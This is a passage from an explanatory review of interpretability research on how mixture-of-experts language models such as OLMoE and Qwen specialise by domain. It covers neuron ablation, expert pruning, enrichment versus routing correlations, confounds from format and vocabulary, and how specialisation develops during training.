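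Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether removing the maths neurons also damages programming or medicine. Removing random neurons controls for the number removed but not for their importance, and a model without its most active neurons might fail at any task that requires coherent writing. The Chinese exams offer some evidence that the damage is more specific. Removing the neurons for open-ended Chinese text lowered the exam score by only 8 points, although that set was just as large and also contained highly active neurons. But the two Chinese sets differ in format, so this doesn't show that the damage stays within a subject.

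An earlier experiment has the same limitation. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the 5% of neurons most active on medical text reduced medical performance by 62.6%. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) does compare effects across domains, though its domains are broad abilities such as language and formal reasoning. Removing the language neurons reduced accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. Groups of neurons can therefore be selective, but this result may not extend to subjects such as medicine and law.

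The comparison with REAP, which deletes whole experts, gives more direct evidence about experts. After REAP removed half of Qwen3's experts, the model scored 87.8% in programming (87.2% before) and 93.6% on a set of harder maths problems (96.0% before). But its score fell from 83.4% to 46.4% on the Chinese exams, and from 51.5% to 19.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The remaining experts evidently suffice for programming and those maths problems but not for the exams. Answer format alone doesn't explain this, because the model also has to write out its answers to GPQA.

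### Enrichment and routing

Zhou and colleagues next asked whether the router prefers the experts that contain a domain's neurons. They used only exclusive neurons, those selected for exactly one of the nine groups, which make up 28% to 40% of a group's selection. An expert's enrichment for a group is the group's share of the expert's exclusive neurons divided by its share of all exclusive neurons in the layer. In an invented layer with 1,000 exclusive neurons, two experts might look like this:

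| | Medical exclusive neurons | All exclusive neurons | Medical share | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 1 |
| Expert A | 12 | 40 | 30% | 3 |
| Expert B | 20 | 200 | 10% | 1 |

Expert B has more medical neurons than expert A, but only as many as one would expect from its total. Expert A is enriched for medicine, although 28 of its 40 exclusive neurons belong to other groups. (The researchers also require that the excess be statistically significant.)

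On average, 13% to 23% of a layer's experts are enriched for a given group, and these experts hold 66% to 83% of the group's exclusive neurons. Since there are nine groups, the average expert is enriched for between one and two of them, or slightly more than two in Qwen1.5. By this measure, experts are less mixed than the study's main argument suggests, but the measure leaves out most of the neurons that each group uses.

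The researchers compared enrichment with routing on the other half of the documents. They measured routing as an expert's share of the router's choices for a group minus its average share for the other eight groups. The median rank correlation between this difference and enrichment ranged from 0.37 in Qwen1.5 to 0.67 in Qwen3. The paper's introduction gives 0.42 to 0.71, which matches a variant of the score without routing weights. In OLMoE, the enriched experts received 30% of the choices for their own group and 17% of those for other groups. In Qwen1.5, the figures were 27% and 23%.

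Part of this correlation arises because the score adds up contributions over tokens. If an expert receives four times as many medical tokens and its neurons respond to each one as before, their medical scores double. An expert to which the router sends more medical tokens will therefore tend to have more neurons in the medical selection, even if those neurons process medical text no differently from other text. To correct for this, Zhou and colleagues divided each score by the square root of the number of tokens the expert received, which reduced the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.38.

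They call the corrected figures conservative, because frequent use is a real part of an expert's role. That is reasonable for measuring how much a neuron contributes to a domain. But testing whether the router prefers experts whose neurons respond differently to a domain requires measuring response and use separately, so the lower correlations are the relevant ones. The same correction has less effect on the difference between domains. Overlap within a domain still exceeds overlap between domains by 27 to 40 percentage points, compared with 43 to 51 before.

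### Format, samples and the choice of domains

The format of a text strongly affects which neurons matter. Selections for the two formats of one subject overlap by only 27% to 44%, averaged over four selection sizes, while two samples of the same subject and format overlap by 52% to 74%. Format doesn't explain all of the difference between domains, because a gap of at least 40 percentage points remains when all the texts have the same format. However, the split into formats weakens the enrichment analysis, which counts only neurons exclusive to one group. It excludes any neuron selected for both medical conversations and medical exam questions, although these neurons are the strongest candidates for specialising in medicine as a subject.

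Vocabulary doesn't explain the whole difference either. When the researchers counted only tokens that occur in every group, the overlap between domains rose (from 24% to 48% in OLMoE), but 74% to 91% of the original gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained. The same token can therefore activate different neurons depending on its surroundings. However, the test covers only 6 to 11 distinct tokens per model, and the surroundings differ in language and format as well as subject.

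The samples are small. Each half of a group contains 64 documents of at most 2,048 tokens, and many exam questions are much shorter. Both halves come from the same few datasets, so some of the agreement within a domain may reflect dataset style. Selecting medical neurons with one dataset and checking them with another would test this. Questions from PubMedQA also appear in both medical groups, which probably increases the overlap between them.

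The choice of domains also matters. This part of the study omits law and finance, and the multiple-choice maths group includes general science questions. Chinese, as a language, is probably an easy case, since according to *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) earlier studies found that different languages have nearly separate sets of selective neurons. The Chinese groups also combine the language with knowledge about China. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) shows that one can separate the two by removing neurons specific to a culture but not to its language.

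### The same separation with different neurons

The separation between domains is present early in training. After 20 billion tokens, selections in OLMoE overlapped by 70.5% within a domain and 20.8% between domains, a gap of about 50 points. The gap stayed between 48 and 52 points for the rest of training, including the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions. OpenMoE had a smaller gap of 30 to 35 points.

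The neurons responsible changed considerably over OLMoE's main training stage, with a rank correlation of only 0.34 between neurons' importance in the first and last saved versions. Between consecutive saved versions, the correlation was typically 0.94 for neurons and 0.99 for whole experts. Experts should look steadier, because each expert's total adds up 1,024 neurons and many of their changes cancel out.

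Zhou and colleagues also found many periods in which each expert's share of tokens hardly changed while the ranking of neurons did. This supports the earlier caution that experts can keep changing after routing settles. However, routing may not have settled in these periods, because an expert can receive different tokens while its share stays the same.

The study doesn't include an untrained model for comparison. Different texts produce different hidden states, so even random weights might create some separation between domains. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap at 20 billion tokens came from training.

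### How far this reconciles the rival findings

An expert can contain neurons for several domains but have more for one than for the others, and the router can moderately favour it for that domain. This would explain how OLMoE can have clear routing preferences without any expert that specialises in a single domain. It doesn't explain why Mixtral's router routes text from different sources almost alike, because neither Mixtral nor gpt-oss-20b is among the six models.

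The results also do not establish what the neurons in a mixed expert do, because they are compatible with both the superposed specialisation hypothesis and the narrow tasks that Herbst and colleagues propose. For example, an expert that closes brackets could have neurons in both the maths and the code selections, and would count as mixed in a study that divides text into nine broad groups.

In *Specialization through Collaboration*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues look for specialisation in units larger than an expert and find semantically coherent groups of experts that work together across layers. A domain could therefore depend on a particular combination of experts as well as on particular neurons within them. To connect these accounts, researchers could describe what each exclusive neuron responds to, then check whether an expert's medical neurons contribute to the same task as its neurons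 for other domains.
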